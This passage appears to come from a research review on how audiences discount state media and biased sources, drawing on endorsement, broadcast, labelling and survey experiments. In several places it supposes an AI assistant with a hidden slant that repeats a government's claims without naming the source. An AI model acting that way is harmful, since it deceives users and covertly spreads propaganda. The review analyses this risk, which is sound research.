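Here P is the probability, judged in advance, that the paper would make this endorsement. The point z on a standard normal curve has a share P of the area to its right, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. Credibility is about 0.2 when P is 90 per cent, 0.8 when P is 50 per cent and 1.06 when P is 35 per cent. Knight and Chiang estimated P from the paper's owner and its readers' voting intentions before the endorsement. They found that each unit of credibility moved about 2.9 per cent of readers towards the endorsed candidate.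 Some of their estimates for 2000 follow.

| Newspaper | Predicted chance of endorsing Gore | Candidate endorsed | Readers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| *Dallas Morning News* | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| *Washington Post* | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| *Denver Post* | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

These figures come from applying the model to each paper, so they can't test whether readers discount endorsements for bias. To test that, Knight and Chiang estimated the effect of an endorsement's credibility alongside the effect of the endorsement itself. Credibility predicted the change in voting intentions, and the endorsement itself added nothing. If readers ignored bias, every endorsement would have moved them about equally. When Brown University (2011) announced the published version of the paper, Knight said that voters "attempt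 to filter out any bias in media coverage of politics".

If readers discount endorsements this thoroughly, a newspaper's known bias gains its favoured party nothing on average. By the same formula, a *New York Times* endorsement of Bush would have moved about 5 per cent of its readers. There was a nine in ten chance that the paper would endorse Gore and gain him roughly half a per cent of its readers, and a one in ten chance that it would endorse Bush and lose Gore 5 per cent, so the expected gain and loss cancel out.

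The cancellation depends on readers knowing the bias. If they had believed that the *Times* was equally likely to endorse either man, its endorsement of Gore would have moved about 2.3 per cent of them, roughly four times as many, even though the paper would still have endorsed him nine times in ten. This gives a rough idea of how much more persuasive a partisan source, including an AI assistant with a hidden slant, could be if people thought it was neutral. But neutrality isn't the most persuasive reputation, because an endorsement from a paper that readers expected to support Bush would have helped Gore more.

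Other explanations are possible. Endorsements of Gore in the *Times* may have had little effect because most of its readers already supported him, but Knight and Chiang found a larger effect of credibility among people who called themselves moderates than in the full sample. Candidates may also have won over both newspapers and voters by visiting their cities. The researchers can't rule this out, but about 45 per cent of the papers they checked endorsed on the same Sunday before the election in both years, which suggests that the timing was mostly routine.

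Some of the statistical results are fragile. The effect of credibility is significant only at the 10 per cent level if each paper's readers are allowed to follow their own trend over the campaign. It isn't significant for 2000 alone, or if the predictions use the views of everyone in a paper's market instead of those of its actual readers. The *Denver Post* might also have persuaded more people partly because it wrote a better editorial, since a newspaper about to surprise its readers has good reason to argue its case carefully.

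### Distrust of the sender or dislike of the message

A more basic limitation is that the broadcast studies compare people who could hear a state's message with people who couldn't, and none compares the same message with and without the state's name. In January 1933, the control and content of German radio changed at the same time. A pro-Western Ukrainian who is unmoved by a Russian news programme may distrust Russia or may simply think the programme is wrong.

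The difference greatly affects what an assistant could add. Suppose one Ukrainian viewer gives a claim a probability of 0.5 but has no trust in the Russian channel making it. Under the discounting formula from the previous section, her probability stays at 0.5. Her neighbour has a trust of 0.5 in the channel but gives the claim a probability of only 0.01, which rises to 0.02 after the broadcast. Neither would change their vote, and a researcher with only the election results couldn't tell them apart. If an assistant that both trust at 0.9 then makes the same claim without naming the channel, her probability rises to 0.91, while his rises only to 0.09 and he still thinks the claim is very likely false.

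Peisakhin and Rozenas split the audience by past votes, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a vote for a pro-Russian candidate probably indicates both trust in Russian television and agreement with what it broadcasts. The pogroms of 1349 are a better measure in this respect because they are evidence of attitudes to Jews but are not direct evidence of trust in a twentieth-century broadcaster. The German split therefore looks more like a response to the message than discounting of the source. If so, an anonymous broadcast might have divided German cities in much the same way.

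A broadcast may also have no effect in a hostile area because people there switched it off. Results opposite to what the broadcaster intended are more informative, because at least some people must have been listening. In Croatia, DellaVigna and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of content by playing radio excerpts to students. An excerpt from Serbian public radio increased hostility towards Serbs more than one from B92, an independent Serbian station. But the excerpts also differed in their news items and songs, and one of the public radio songs celebrated a paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. An experiment would have to change only the label to separate the effect of the sender from that of the message.

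The endorsement study comes closest to doing this with real voters, and it gives better evidence of source discounting than the broadcast studies do. It also fits the previous section's prediction that a source with a known bias persuades most when it speaks against its own side.

### Why experiments rarely find backfire

Controlled experiments on individuals rarely find the kind of backfire seen in the German and Ukrainian data. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They tested corrections of factual errors on 52 politically divisive issues, where people might be expected to resist correction. No correction made people believe the error more strongly. Swire-Thompson and colleagues, whose review the first section mentioned, also conclude that backfire is not a robust phenomenon.

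Part of the disagreement may come from chance. Researchers who divide an audience in several ways are more likely to find a group that moved away from the message, and the negative estimates from Germany apply to one subgroup under one measure of its history. This is a reason for caution about the size of the German effect, especially for deportations. But the Ukrainian study found some backfire with a different medium and a more direct measure of people's views, so chance seems unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

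The two kinds of research also measure different outcomes. Wood and Porter asked whether people accepted a fact, while the field studies counted votes, letters and deportations. Someone can accept every fact in a hostile broadcast and still vote against the country that sent it, because the broadcast angered her or showed her what that country intends. As the previous section explained, propaganda can lower a listener's opinion of a government without lowering her belief in any particular claim. Field studies would record such a reaction as backfire, but questions about the facts would not detect it.

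The sources and the amount of exposure differ too. A participant in a correction experiment reads a short factual text that nobody has much reason to resent, while a pro-Western Ukrainian in 2014 could watch months of coverage from a state that had just annexed part of her country. They are unlikely to react the same way, so results from one setting shouldn't be used to predict the other.

Finally, election results include the votes of people who never heard the broadcast. A villager angered by something on Serbian radio may complain to her neighbours or paint a slogan on a wall, and people who hear or see this may vote differently. In an experiment where participants answer questions alone, a few minutes after reading a text, they have no chance to influence one another in this way.

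## Experiments that name or hide a state source

Unlike the broadcast studies, an experiment can change the name on a message without changing the message. A reader might rate an article from a Russian state outlet as untrustworthy, still believe its main claim, and decide not to share it because her friends would object to the outlet. Researchers measure these reactions separately, as rated credibility, belief and sharing. The source-credibility limit is a claim about belief, but many experiments instead measure credibility, because ratings are easy to collect, or sharing, because social media companies care about it.

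### *Pravda* and the atomic submarine

Hovland and Weiss hid the purpose of their 1951 experiment from the students. The students first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which also asked them to rate the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. Oppenheimer was rated trustworthy by 94 per cent of them, and *Pravda* by 1 per cent. Five days later, a guest lecturer handed out booklets for them to read, presenting them as material for a talk about communication.

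Each article had two versions that used much the same facts to argue for opposite conclusions. Either source could plausibly have written either version, so a student might find *Pravda* arguing either that a workable atomic submarine was possible or that it wasn't.

The students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, answering 82 per cent of the factual questions correctly for the distrusted sources and 84 per cent for the trusted ones. Opinion change differed far more between the two. Hovland and Weiss measured it as the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards an article's conclusion minus the percentage in which a student moved away. The later figures are the initial result plus the changes they report over the next four weeks.

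| Article | Trusted source, at once | Distrusted source, at once | Trusted source, four weeks later | Distrusted source, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamine drugs | 22.6% | 13.3% | 16.1% | 20.0% |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 13.9% |
| Steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 23.0% | 6.6% | 12.3% | 14.0% |

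Immediately after the reading, the distrusted sources had less than a third of the effect of the trusted ones. *Pravda* had no net effect, although its readers did slightly better on the factual questions than Oppenheimer's readers. Some *Pravda* readers may have moved towards the article's conclusion while an equal number moved away from it.

The article on cinemas didn't fit the pattern. Its distrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, persuaded slightly more students than *Fortune* magazine did. The students may have thought she knew about cinemas, even if they distrusted her in general.

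Only 61 students attended all three sessions of the experiment, and the immediate figures for submarines come from 25 readers of Oppenheimer and 36 of *Pravda*. There was also no unsigned article, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from distrust of *Pravda* and how much from trust in Oppenheimer. An AI assistant that repeated *Pravda*'s article would avoid that distrust without necessarily gaining the trust readers had in Oppenheimer. *Pravda* would therefore probably have gained less by publishing anonymously than the 16-point gap between trusted and distrusted sources.

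### How the discount fades

After four weeks, the gap in agreement between the trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared. Agreement with the distrusted sources had risen from 6.6 to 14.0 per cent. Ordinary forgetting could explain a fall in agreement with the trusted sources, but not this rise, since forgetting part of an article doesn't make it more persuasive.

This rise is the sleeper effect that Hovland and Weiss were testing for. They suggest that readers stop connecting the content with its source faster than they forget the content. Readers needn't forget the source altogether. Among students who had not initially agreed with a distrusted source, 55 per cent could still name it after four weeks, down from 93 per cent. A student could remember reading something in *Pravda* and still not think of it when answering a questionnaire about submarines.

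If that explanation is right, reminding people of the source should restore the discount. Kelman and Hovland (1953) tested this several weeks after a talk by reminding some participants who the speaker was, then asking all of them for their opinions again. Trusted speakers were no longer more persuasive than distrusted ones, except among participants who got the reminder.

Later researchers often failed to find the sleeper effect, so the conditions matter. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis of the available experiments, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that persuasion grew over time when the arguments and the reason for doubting the source had both made a strong impression at first. It grew more when people were able and willing to think about the message, and when they learned about the source only after reading it. The Yale booklets met the last condition by printing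 the source's name at the end of each article. A link at the bottom of an AI assistant's answer would also meet it, but a label above a social media post doesn't.

There is some evidence that the discount readers apply to state media today fades with time. In *Effects of state-sponsored political posts on perceived credibility and persuasion*, Shen, Shoenberger and colleagues (2025) compared political posts by state-controlled media with posts by a non-governmental organisation. Participants rated the state posts as less credible and less persuasive immediately after seeing them, but the difference shrank after a delay. These are ratings, and a reader may call a post unpersuasive even though it has changed her mind. The difference might also have shrunk because people had forgotten the posts and rated them all near the middle. Still, the finding fits the Yale result and suggests that experiments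 that question people within minutes of reading measure the discount near its peak, so a government may gain less in the long run from hiding its name than those experiments imply.

### An outlet with no history

*Pravda* was a foreign communist newspaper and Oppenheimer was a famous physicist writing about physics, so they differed in much more than how far the students trusted them. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) avoided this problem in *When Do Sources Persuade?* by inventing a news outlet, 24hr Nation, and giving it different reputations.

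The study surveyed 2,497 Americans in October 2020 and surveyed as many of them as possible again in two later rounds. Some participants read that the editors of the outlet 24hr Nation had won an award for independent journalism, and others read that its owners had won an "Ignoble Press Award". In the second round, a fictitious watchdog reported that the outlet met all its standards or that it severely violated them. A control group saw only the outlet's name and logo. The bad publicity lowered trust in the outlet by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and about half of the effect on its reputation remained roughly six days later.

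Participants also read opinion articles under the outlet's name. One argued for short-time work, a policy in which the state tops up the wages of employees whose hours have been cut. The outlet's reputation made no detectable difference to that article's effect, but it did matter for two articles that took Republican positions. In the control group, an article for gun rights left readers 0.22 points less favourable to gun rights than people who had read something unrelated. It left readers who had seen the good publicity 0.34 points more favourable. For an article supporting tariffs, the equivalent effects were −0.18 points in the control group and 0.38 points among readers who had seen the good publicity. The tariff result holds after adjusting for participants' characteristics, but the gun result doesn't.

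Bad publicity about the outlet is more like a state label than good publicity is, but it didn't clearly make any of the articles less persuasive. If anything, it made the case for tariffs more persuasive, which no account of discounting predicts. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess suggest that both kinds of publicity may have made the outlet more familiar.

The change in trust may also have been too small to affect belief much. A fall of 0.55 points is about 14 per cent of the scale. If it lowers an undecided reader's trust from 0.50 to 0.36, then under the discounting formula her belief in a bare assertion should end at 0.61 instead of 0.67. The difference should be smaller still if the article gives reasons she can judge for herself. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small effect. The difference in trust was much larger at Yale, where almost everyone trusted one source and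 almost nobody trusted the other.

### Labels that readers overlook

From August 2020 until April 2023, Twitter put labels such as "China state-affiliated media" in small grey text under the names of certain accounts. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) tested that design on 2,555 Americans in May 2022. Each participant rated the accuracy of 16 tweets, six of which came from state outlets. The researchers attributed those six to *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that few participants knew. About 13 per cent said they had heard of it, and 12 per cent said the same of an outlet that didn't exist.

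Participants who saw no labels rated the accuracy of the false state tweets at 1.92 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.99 when the tag named China, 1.98 when it named Serbia and 1.92 when it named no country. None of these differences is statistically significant. The tags also had no measurable effect on trust in *Global Times* or belief in true tweets. The average fell to 1.73 when the false tweets had blue labels beneath them stating that independent fact-checkers had found the information false.

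The simplest explanation is that people didn't notice the tags. Between 15 and 31 per cent of participants in the three tagged groups recalled a state media tag and no other label, as did 11 per cent of those shown no labels. Yet 84 per cent of participants could pick out a tweet they had read, so they were paying attention to the content.

Inattention may not fully explain why the state media tags had no clear effect on ratings. A label's average effect is the share of readers who notice it multiplied by its effect on those who do. About 52 per cent recalled the fact-check, so its average effect of −0.19 implies roughly −0.37 for each person who noticed. On average, about 24 per cent recalled a state media tag. If the tag had affected them as strongly, it would have lowered the average rating by about 0.09, but the statistical range for its effect runs only from −0.03 to 0.09. This calculation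 is rough because recall is an imperfect measure of noticing. Still, a tag should be expected to have less effect than a fact-check, because it identifies who made a claim but not whether the claim is false.

Some readers may also take the tag as a recommendation. A third of participants said they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately. Among them, tags naming China or Serbia raised belief in the false tweets by about 0.12 points. That reaction would be reasonable for people who think of state media as something like the BBC. Betzer and colleagues didn't plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

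More visible labels seem to work better. According to Betzer and colleagues, two earlier experiments on Russian state media found that labels reduced belief in false content. One used a red alert symbol, and the other found the strongest effects when the label appeared on top of a YouTube video rather than beneath it. But only 51 per cent of people who had seen the YouTube label could say that Russia's RT was state-funded, compared with just over 40 per cent of those who hadn't.

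The evidence on sharing and other engagement is more favourable to labels. Betzer and colleagues report that Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2023) found that Facebook's "state-controlled media" labels could reduce engagement with posts, but only when users noticed the labels, and that they worked better for a country people already disliked. They also cite a comparison of Twitter data in which sharing of Chinese state media appeared to fall after Twitter introduced its tags. Engagement with state accounts seems to have risen again once Twitter removed them. Comparisons over time are weaker evidence than experiments, because a platform may change what it recommends in the same period.

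People may share a post less without believing it less, because sharing a foreign government's post can embarrass them even if they think it is true. Users of an AI assistant don't have this reason to hesitate when the assistant gives them the claim without naming the government.

### Telling readers about RT

Experimenters can make sure that people notice a source by telling them about it. Fisher (2020), in *Demonizing the enemy*, gave Americans an RT article that criticised the Ukrainian government over human rights violations. He varied whether they knew about the article's Russian-funded source and that source's intentions. The article lowered readers' opinion of Ukraine whether or not they knew the source.

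Carter and Carter (2021), in *Questioning More*, found that exposure to RT increased support for America's withdrawal from its role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points, among supporters of both parties. The effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT. Exposure had no effect on Americans' views of their own country's politics or of the Russian government.

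Carter and Carter argue that people's beliefs about foreign affairs are easier to change than their beliefs about conditions at home, which they can compare with their own experience. Discounting may also fail because a sender's interest is harder to see in some subjects than in others. A reader who finds RT praising the Russian government knows why RT would do so. If RT argues that America is doing too much abroad, Russia's interest in persuading her is less obvious, and she may already have had the same thought herself.

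Both results are compatible with disclosure having some effect. A persuasive effect that fell from 20 points to 10 when the source was disclosed would still have persisted. Detecting a difference between two effects also takes far more participants than detecting either effect, so an experiment can easily show that an article persuades people but miss a modest discount from naming the source.

*The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* (Peterson and Allamong, 2022) puts a limit on how large such a difference could be. It reports five experiments in two surveys, with 6,042 and 5,068 Americans. Participants read an article attributed to a familiar outlet, the same article attributed to an unfamiliar one, or nothing. In two experiments, the familiar outlet was *USA Today* and the unfamiliar one was RT. The other three compared large newspapers from the participant's state with partisan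 or fictional local websites.

| Subject of the article | Effect under *USA Today*'s name | Effect under RT's name |
|---|---|---|
| Division in American politics | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Threat of cyberattacks | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The two effects on the first subject are too small to be statistically certain. Across all five experiments, articles moved opinion by 0.11 standard deviations under familiar names and 0.10 under unfamiliar ones. The researchers could rule out an advantage for familiar outlets of more than 0.04, roughly a third of the articles' effect. Most participants had noticed the names, since 74 per cent recalled the right one afterwards.

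However, an outlet's name doesn't always tell readers which state is behind it. The name RT doesn't include the word "Russia", and only about a fifth of participants had heard of the unfamiliar outlets. Participants gave those unfamiliar outlets an average trust rating of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.51 they gave the familiar ones. Readers seem to treat a name they don't recognise as roughly neutral. A state outlet with a bland name may therefore already have much of the apparent neutrality that people worry about in AI assistants.

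The two scores were so close partly because trust in established media had fallen. The share of Americans who rated *USA Today* as believable dropped from 72 per cent in 1986 to 48 per cent in 2012. The discount on a state source shrinks when people lose confidence in the outlets it competes with.

### Chinese state media under its own name and others

The largest effects in this literature come from videos with clear source labels. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2022) tested real messages from the Chinese and American governments on 6,276 people in 19 countries, from Kenya and Peru to Singapore and the United Kingdom. Participants watched two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two videos about nature. Among those who watched the nature videos, 16 per cent preferred China's political system to America's, compared with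 54 per cent of those who watched the Chinese videos. According to the published version (2025), the average participant moved from a slight preference for the American model to a slight preference for the Chinese one.

The economic results were similar. The Diplomat's *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), by a member of the research team, reports that the share preferring China's economic model rose from 30 to 58 per cent. It also reports that 32 per cent preferred China's political system after watching one video from each side. Stanford SCCEI's *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?* reports a rise of only 6 percentage points for that group, so the effect of hearing both governments is less certain than the effect of hearing China alone.

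If people had fully discounted the Chinese videos, support would have stayed at 16 per cent. One reason it rose may be that many participants knew too little about China to question them. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, notes that 43 per cent of those who had watched only nature videos thought China had a democratic political system. The videos also concentrated on growth and competent government, where China has real achievements. But participants answered straight after watching, and nobody saw the same videos without the label. The experiment shows that a labelled state source can persuade, but not how much more it would have persuaded without the label.

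Americans, who weren't among the 19 nationalities, reacted very differently to Chinese state media in a later experiment. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Most could skip any video, as on the real app. Among them, a feed that included Chinese state media lowered favourability towards China by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, while a feed with videos by pro-China influencers, who had no open tie to the government, raised it by 0.21.

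The 0.30 difference may reflect the content of the videos as well as the state's name. The influencers showed modern cities, electric cars and fast trains, while the state outlets also showed military parades and officials criticising the United States. An American could dislike those videos whoever had posted them. Incerti and colleagues say that the message and the messenger may both have mattered and that their design can't separate them. The state video with the most negative estimate showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road. That content seems unlikely to offend, so viewers might have been reacting to the messenger. But people saw several state videos in one sitting, so the estimate for one clip partly reflects the others.

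Governments can also use a newspaper in the country they want to influence. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, paid Taiwanese voters to read political news from *The China Times* in the weeks before the 2020 election. A businessman with large interests in mainland China owns the paper, which has reportedly received subsidies and editorial instructions from Beijing. After two weeks, 15.9 per cent of participants who hadn't intended to vote for Beijing's preferred candidate had shifted measurably towards him. The effect came mainly from people who supported no party or already favoured closer ties with China. Reading the paper seems to have worsened attitudes towards China among people who were sceptical of it.

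Kao's comparison group read entertainment news from the same paper, so he varied the message and kept the source fixed, the reverse of what Hovland and Weiss did. The message drew a hostile reaction even under a local paper's name, but the experiment can't show how readers would have reacted had it come from an official Chinese outlet. Sceptical readers may have known that the paper is widely regarded as the most pro-Beijing of Taiwan's major outlets, or they may have recognised the argument and disliked it.

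### What a source's name has to do

When experimenters keep the message the same, the effect of a source's low credibility ranges from blocking belief completely to making no detectable difference. At Yale, attributing a message to *Pravda* blocked belief completely, but for a few weeks at most. In more recent experiments on state outlets, researchers have mostly found that naming the source changes belief little or not at all.

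A source's name can lower a reader's belief only if she notices it, knows which government it refers to, distrusts that government on the subject, and remembers the source when she forms her judgment. These conditions make the results easier to reconcile. At Yale, 93 per cent of readers could name a distrusted source straight after the reading, and 99 per cent didn't consider *Pravda* trustworthy. If the two were unrelated, about 92 per cent of its readers were in a position to discount it.

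In the Twitter experiment, about 24 per cent of participants recalled the tag and 67 per cent had little or no trust in state-affiliated media. Multiplying these shares suggests that only about 16 per cent both recalled the tag and distrusted such media. Even if all of them had ignored the tweets completely, the tweets' average effect would have fallen by at most 16 per cent. Removing the tag, or having an assistant repeat the tweets without it, could therefore add little to their effect on that audience. It could add much more for people with strong views about a famous broadcaster, as audiences of their own government's media often have.

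Readers must notice a source to discount it, but noticing it doesn't guarantee that they will. Fisher told readers about the source, and the article still persuaded them. They may not have distrusted RT on Ukraine, or they may have thought the reported violations were serious regardless of who reported them. In the second case, the article's evidence persuaded readers despite its source, so an assistant that repeated the same evidence would have had no discount to avoid.

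Labels can limit the spread of a message even if most readers don't notice them. If one person in five sees the tag on a post and decides not to share it, the people they would have shared it with never see the post. This may be why sharing appeared to fall after Twitter introduced the tags, even though the same kind of tag changed no beliefs in an experiment where everyone had to read the tweets.

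An assistant could help a state outlet more by extending its audience than by hiding its name. When Peterson and Allamong asked participants which of five national outlets they would like to read, 3 per cent chose RT. When the experiment showed RT's articles to the other 97 per cent, their opinions moved by 0.06 and 0.07 standard deviations. Replacing RT's name with *USA Today*'s made almost no difference to an article's effect, while showing the articles to everyone would multiply RT's audience by about 30. An assistant would reach fewer people, because they have to ask about the subject first.

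## How citizens of authoritarian states judge their own media

Citizens usually know their own government's broadcasters well, whereas foreign readers often overlook or misread a state outlet's name. Ashley Blum's dissertation, *Choosing Propaganda* (2022), concludes that most Russians are at least partly aware that their state media are biased. This awareness does not seem to be enough to make people discount state media, since most Russians kept getting their news from state outlets through two decades of Vladimir Putin's rule, even when independent outlets were freely available online.

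### A blind taste test of Russian news

People might watch state television because they trust the channel, like what it reports, or find it the easiest news to get. Blum's *Preferring Propaganda* separated these reasons with a "blind taste test" of 1,020 Russians in August and September 2021. Each participant read 12 excerpts of about 100 words from the previous ten days' news. Half came from the evening news on Channel One, a state television channel, and half from four independent outlets critical of the Kremlin. The first six excerpts were shown without their source, and the last six with it.

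About 39 per cent of participants regularly used state news and no independent or semi-independent outlet. The table shows how much higher these viewers rated the state excerpts than the independent ones, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Gap with source hidden | Gap with source named |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Important | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| A civic duty to know about | 0.62 | 0.73 |
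| Relevant to me personally | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Likely to come up in conversation | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Politically biased | −0.42 | −0.29 |

State viewers therefore preferred state news even when nobody had told them its source. If they discounted Channel One, naming it should have narrowed the gaps. Most of the gaps widened slightly instead, though no change was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The gap in perceived bias narrowed, but by an amount that could easily be chance.

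The experiment can't rule out that naming the source made a difference. The statistical range for the change in interest runs from −0.05 to 0.52, so naming the source may have done nothing or nearly doubled the preference. Some participants may also have guessed the source of an unlabelled excerpt, especially if they had already seen the story. Blum asked participants whether the excerpts were interesting, important and biased, not whether they believed them.

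Political loyalty explains much of the preference. People who strongly approved of Putin rated the unlabelled state excerpts about 2 points more interesting than people who strongly disapproved of him. His strong supporters were more interested in news of every kind, but the difference was still 1.7 points after Blum adjusted for ratings of independent news. State reports also made their regular viewers feel proud or hopeful more often than independent reports did.

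The audience for independent news, which was 24 per cent of the sample and mostly watched state news too, reacted differently. These people found the two kinds of news about equally interesting when the sources were hidden, but rated independent news about 0.45 points more interesting when the sources were named. That change isn't statistically significant either, but its direction is what would be expected from source discounting.

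### Propaganda that agrees with its audience

In *Rethinking Propaganda*, Shirikov (2022) measured belief directly by asking Russians whether headlines were true or false. He recruited them through Facebook ads in May and June 2020 for an online quiz that tested how well they could spot false news, and his analysis covers 15,637 people. Most of the headlines appeared under the name and logo of a randomly chosen outlet, so one person might see a story attributed to Channel One while another saw the same story attributed to the independent website Meduza.

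Putin's supporters were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to call a story true when it came from a state outlet than when it came from an independent one. In 2019, the polling firm Levada Center interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,608 Russian adults face to face. That survey found a preference in the same direction.

The content of the headlines mattered much more than the outlet. Putin's supporters were 11 points more likely than his critics to believe stories that flattered Russia or attacked the West, and 18 points less likely to believe stories that attacked Russia or flattered the West. The 11-point difference was almost the same among people who saw the headlines without a source.

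Shirikov argues that much propaganda affirms what a government's supporters already believe, and that they come to trust the outlets that do this. In his quiz, 73 per cent of supporters believed an invented story that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife" because of same-sex marriage. Only 23 per cent believed that Pope Francis had given Putin a rare medal for his work for peace. Both stories suited the Kremlin, but in Shirikov's view only the first affirmed supporters' deeply held beliefs.

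A channel can build trust by agreeing with its viewers, without any appeal to emotion. Suppose a viewer thinks a channel is equally likely to be honest or careless, and that a careless channel would endorse any claim half the time. If she gives a claim a 0.9 probability of being true, the channel's endorsement should raise her probability that it is honest from 0.5 to 0.64. If her neighbour starts with the same trust in the channel but gives the claim a probability of 0.1, his trust should fall to 0.17.

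That calculation works only if the viewer suspects the channel of being careless. If she suspects that it would praise the government whatever the facts, its praise gives her no reason to trust it more. Many of Putin's supporters did suspect this. In Shirikov's online survey of 2,100 Russians, 58 per cent of supporters accepted that Channel One was not independent of the authorities. Yet 89 per cent of them said its coverage was mostly accurate, and 53 per cent named it among the outlets they trusted most.

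These answers may be compatible, because a channel can favour the government by choosing which true stories to tell. Blum notes that much state television news in 2021 was accurate on some level but misleading. Viewers may also value a biased channel for its expertise. *Choosing Propaganda* finds that Russians credit state outlets with better access to information, and a viewer who wants to know what the government is planning has good reason to watch the government's channel. A third possibility, Shirikov's own explanation, is that people enjoy hearing their side's case and don't hold its partiality against it. Whatever the reason, viewers can believe that a source is biased without discounting what it reports, so a survey with questions only about bias won't show whether they discount it.

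His results also conflict with the prediction that a source gains credibility by speaking against its own interest. On that prediction, a story critical of Russia should be more convincing from Channel One than from an opposition radio station, because Channel One has reason to suppress it. Strong supporters found such stories no more believable from state outlets than from independent ones, although they usually find state outlets more believable. The statistical ranges overlap, so this result is tentative. If it holds, a state broadcaster that admitted failures to win over sceptics could lose some of its existing audience's trust.

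### Heavy-handed propaganda in China

Not all propaganda pleases a government's supporters. In April 2016, Huang recruited 598 people from a Chinese crowdsourcing website and showed most of them one of three real pieces of state propaganda. The first was an extravagant poem praising Xi Jinping, written by an editor at the official news agency. The second was an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. The third was a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with that year's televised New Year gala, which Chinese internet users had widely mocked. A control group saw none.

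| Message | Change in opinion of the country and government | Change in willingness to protest |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Attack on Ren | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Report on the gala | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| All three combined | −0.19 | −0.07 |

The opinion score is the sum of five answers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so it fell by about 4 per cent of its possible range. Willingness to protest, a single answer on the same scale, fell by about 7 per cent of the range. The gala report had no clear effect on opinion, perhaps because its language was blander. These changes are modest, but participants had probably seen some of the material before, which would have weakened its effect.

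The combination fits Huang's theory that crude propaganda displays a government's strength. It fits Shirikov's account less well, because no group of participants came to think better of the government. Even people who had said China needs a strong government reacted badly to at least some of the messages. But a poem idolising a leader resembles the story about the Pope's medal more than the one about California, and most of Putin's supporters didn't believe the medal story. Loyal citizens may welcome propaganda that takes their side against the West and still find flattery of the leader embarrassing.

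Chinese propaganda in more ordinary formats does persuade viewers. In *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, Pan, Shao and Xu (2020) made videos that closely resembled Chinese state news and found that viewers moved towards the policies the videos supported. The effect lasted up to 48 hours and didn't depend on viewers' existing political views. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) attribute propaganda's power to the emotional pull of formats such as television dramas.

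Huang didn't vary the source of his messages, so his experiment can't show how much of the bad reaction was due to the state's name. Removing the name would do little to improve reactions to the poem, which would be just as extravagant if it were anonymous. An AI assistant, however, would probably turn the same praise into a few measured sentences about Xi's record. That would remove the crude style as well as the source, and judging by Huang's evidence, the style may have caused much of the bad reaction.

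### Praise from foreign sources

Governments also rely on other people's credibility. Fang (2022), in *Praise from the International Community*, searched 31 major Chinese news outlets for foreign experts who spoke well of China. Over four sample years between 2010 and 2016, the outlets quoted 723 such experts from 67 countries. The Communist Party's main newspaper filled a page with foreigners praising the Party's self-discipline, including Egon Krenz, the last communist leader of East Germany. A commercially run daily also gave two pages to 27 foreign politicians and scholars who approved of the government's latest five-year plan.

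Fang argues that Chinese readers have more confidence in a Harvard professor than in a professor at the Party's own school, even if both say the same thing. This is the closest older parallel to an assistant that repeats a state's claims, because the government supplies or selects the message and a source with a better reputation delivers it. When the People's Daily quotes a Harvard professor, though, readers can see that a state newspaper chose the quotation, and may wonder whether the professor really said it. Someone who reads the same claim in an assistant's answer may see no sign that a government was involved.

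In *Internationalized Propaganda*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Wu (2025) used a survey experiment in China to test the effect of foreign sources. Strong nationalists trusted pro-government messages from domestic sources, while weak nationalists trusted such messages from foreign sources that usually criticise the government. The second result resembles how American newspaper readers responded to unexpected endorsements.

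Among foreign sources, however, both groups found the message more credible when the source came from a country friendly to the Chinese government, or when they were told that the source supported that government. A reader who corrected for bias would instead give more weight to praise from a habitual critic. Wu's exploratory analysis suggests that participants gave little deliberate thought to differences between sources and had an implicit preference for the government's side. Alternatively, they may have doubted that a habitual critic would say such a thing, and so distrusted the quotation.

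In *How Useful is a Useful Idiot?*, McNamee and Liang showed about 4,800 people in China and the United States videos in which either Americans or Chinese people praised the freedom and safety of life in China. Overall, Chinese viewers were no more persuaded by the American speakers than by the Chinese ones, while American viewers were more persuaded by the Americans. Similarly, Incerti and colleagues found that influencers improved China's image among Americans more than state media did.

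The two studies of Chinese audiences may be compatible. If strong nationalists prefer a Chinese speaker and weak nationalists prefer a foreign one, the two preferences could cancel out in an average. A foreign-made assistant that repeated Beijing's claims might then be more convincing than a domestic newspaper to the least nationalistic citizens, but could be less convincing to the rest. This is a guess based on experiments with human speakers whose nationality the audience knew, whereas many people may never consider an assistant's nationality.

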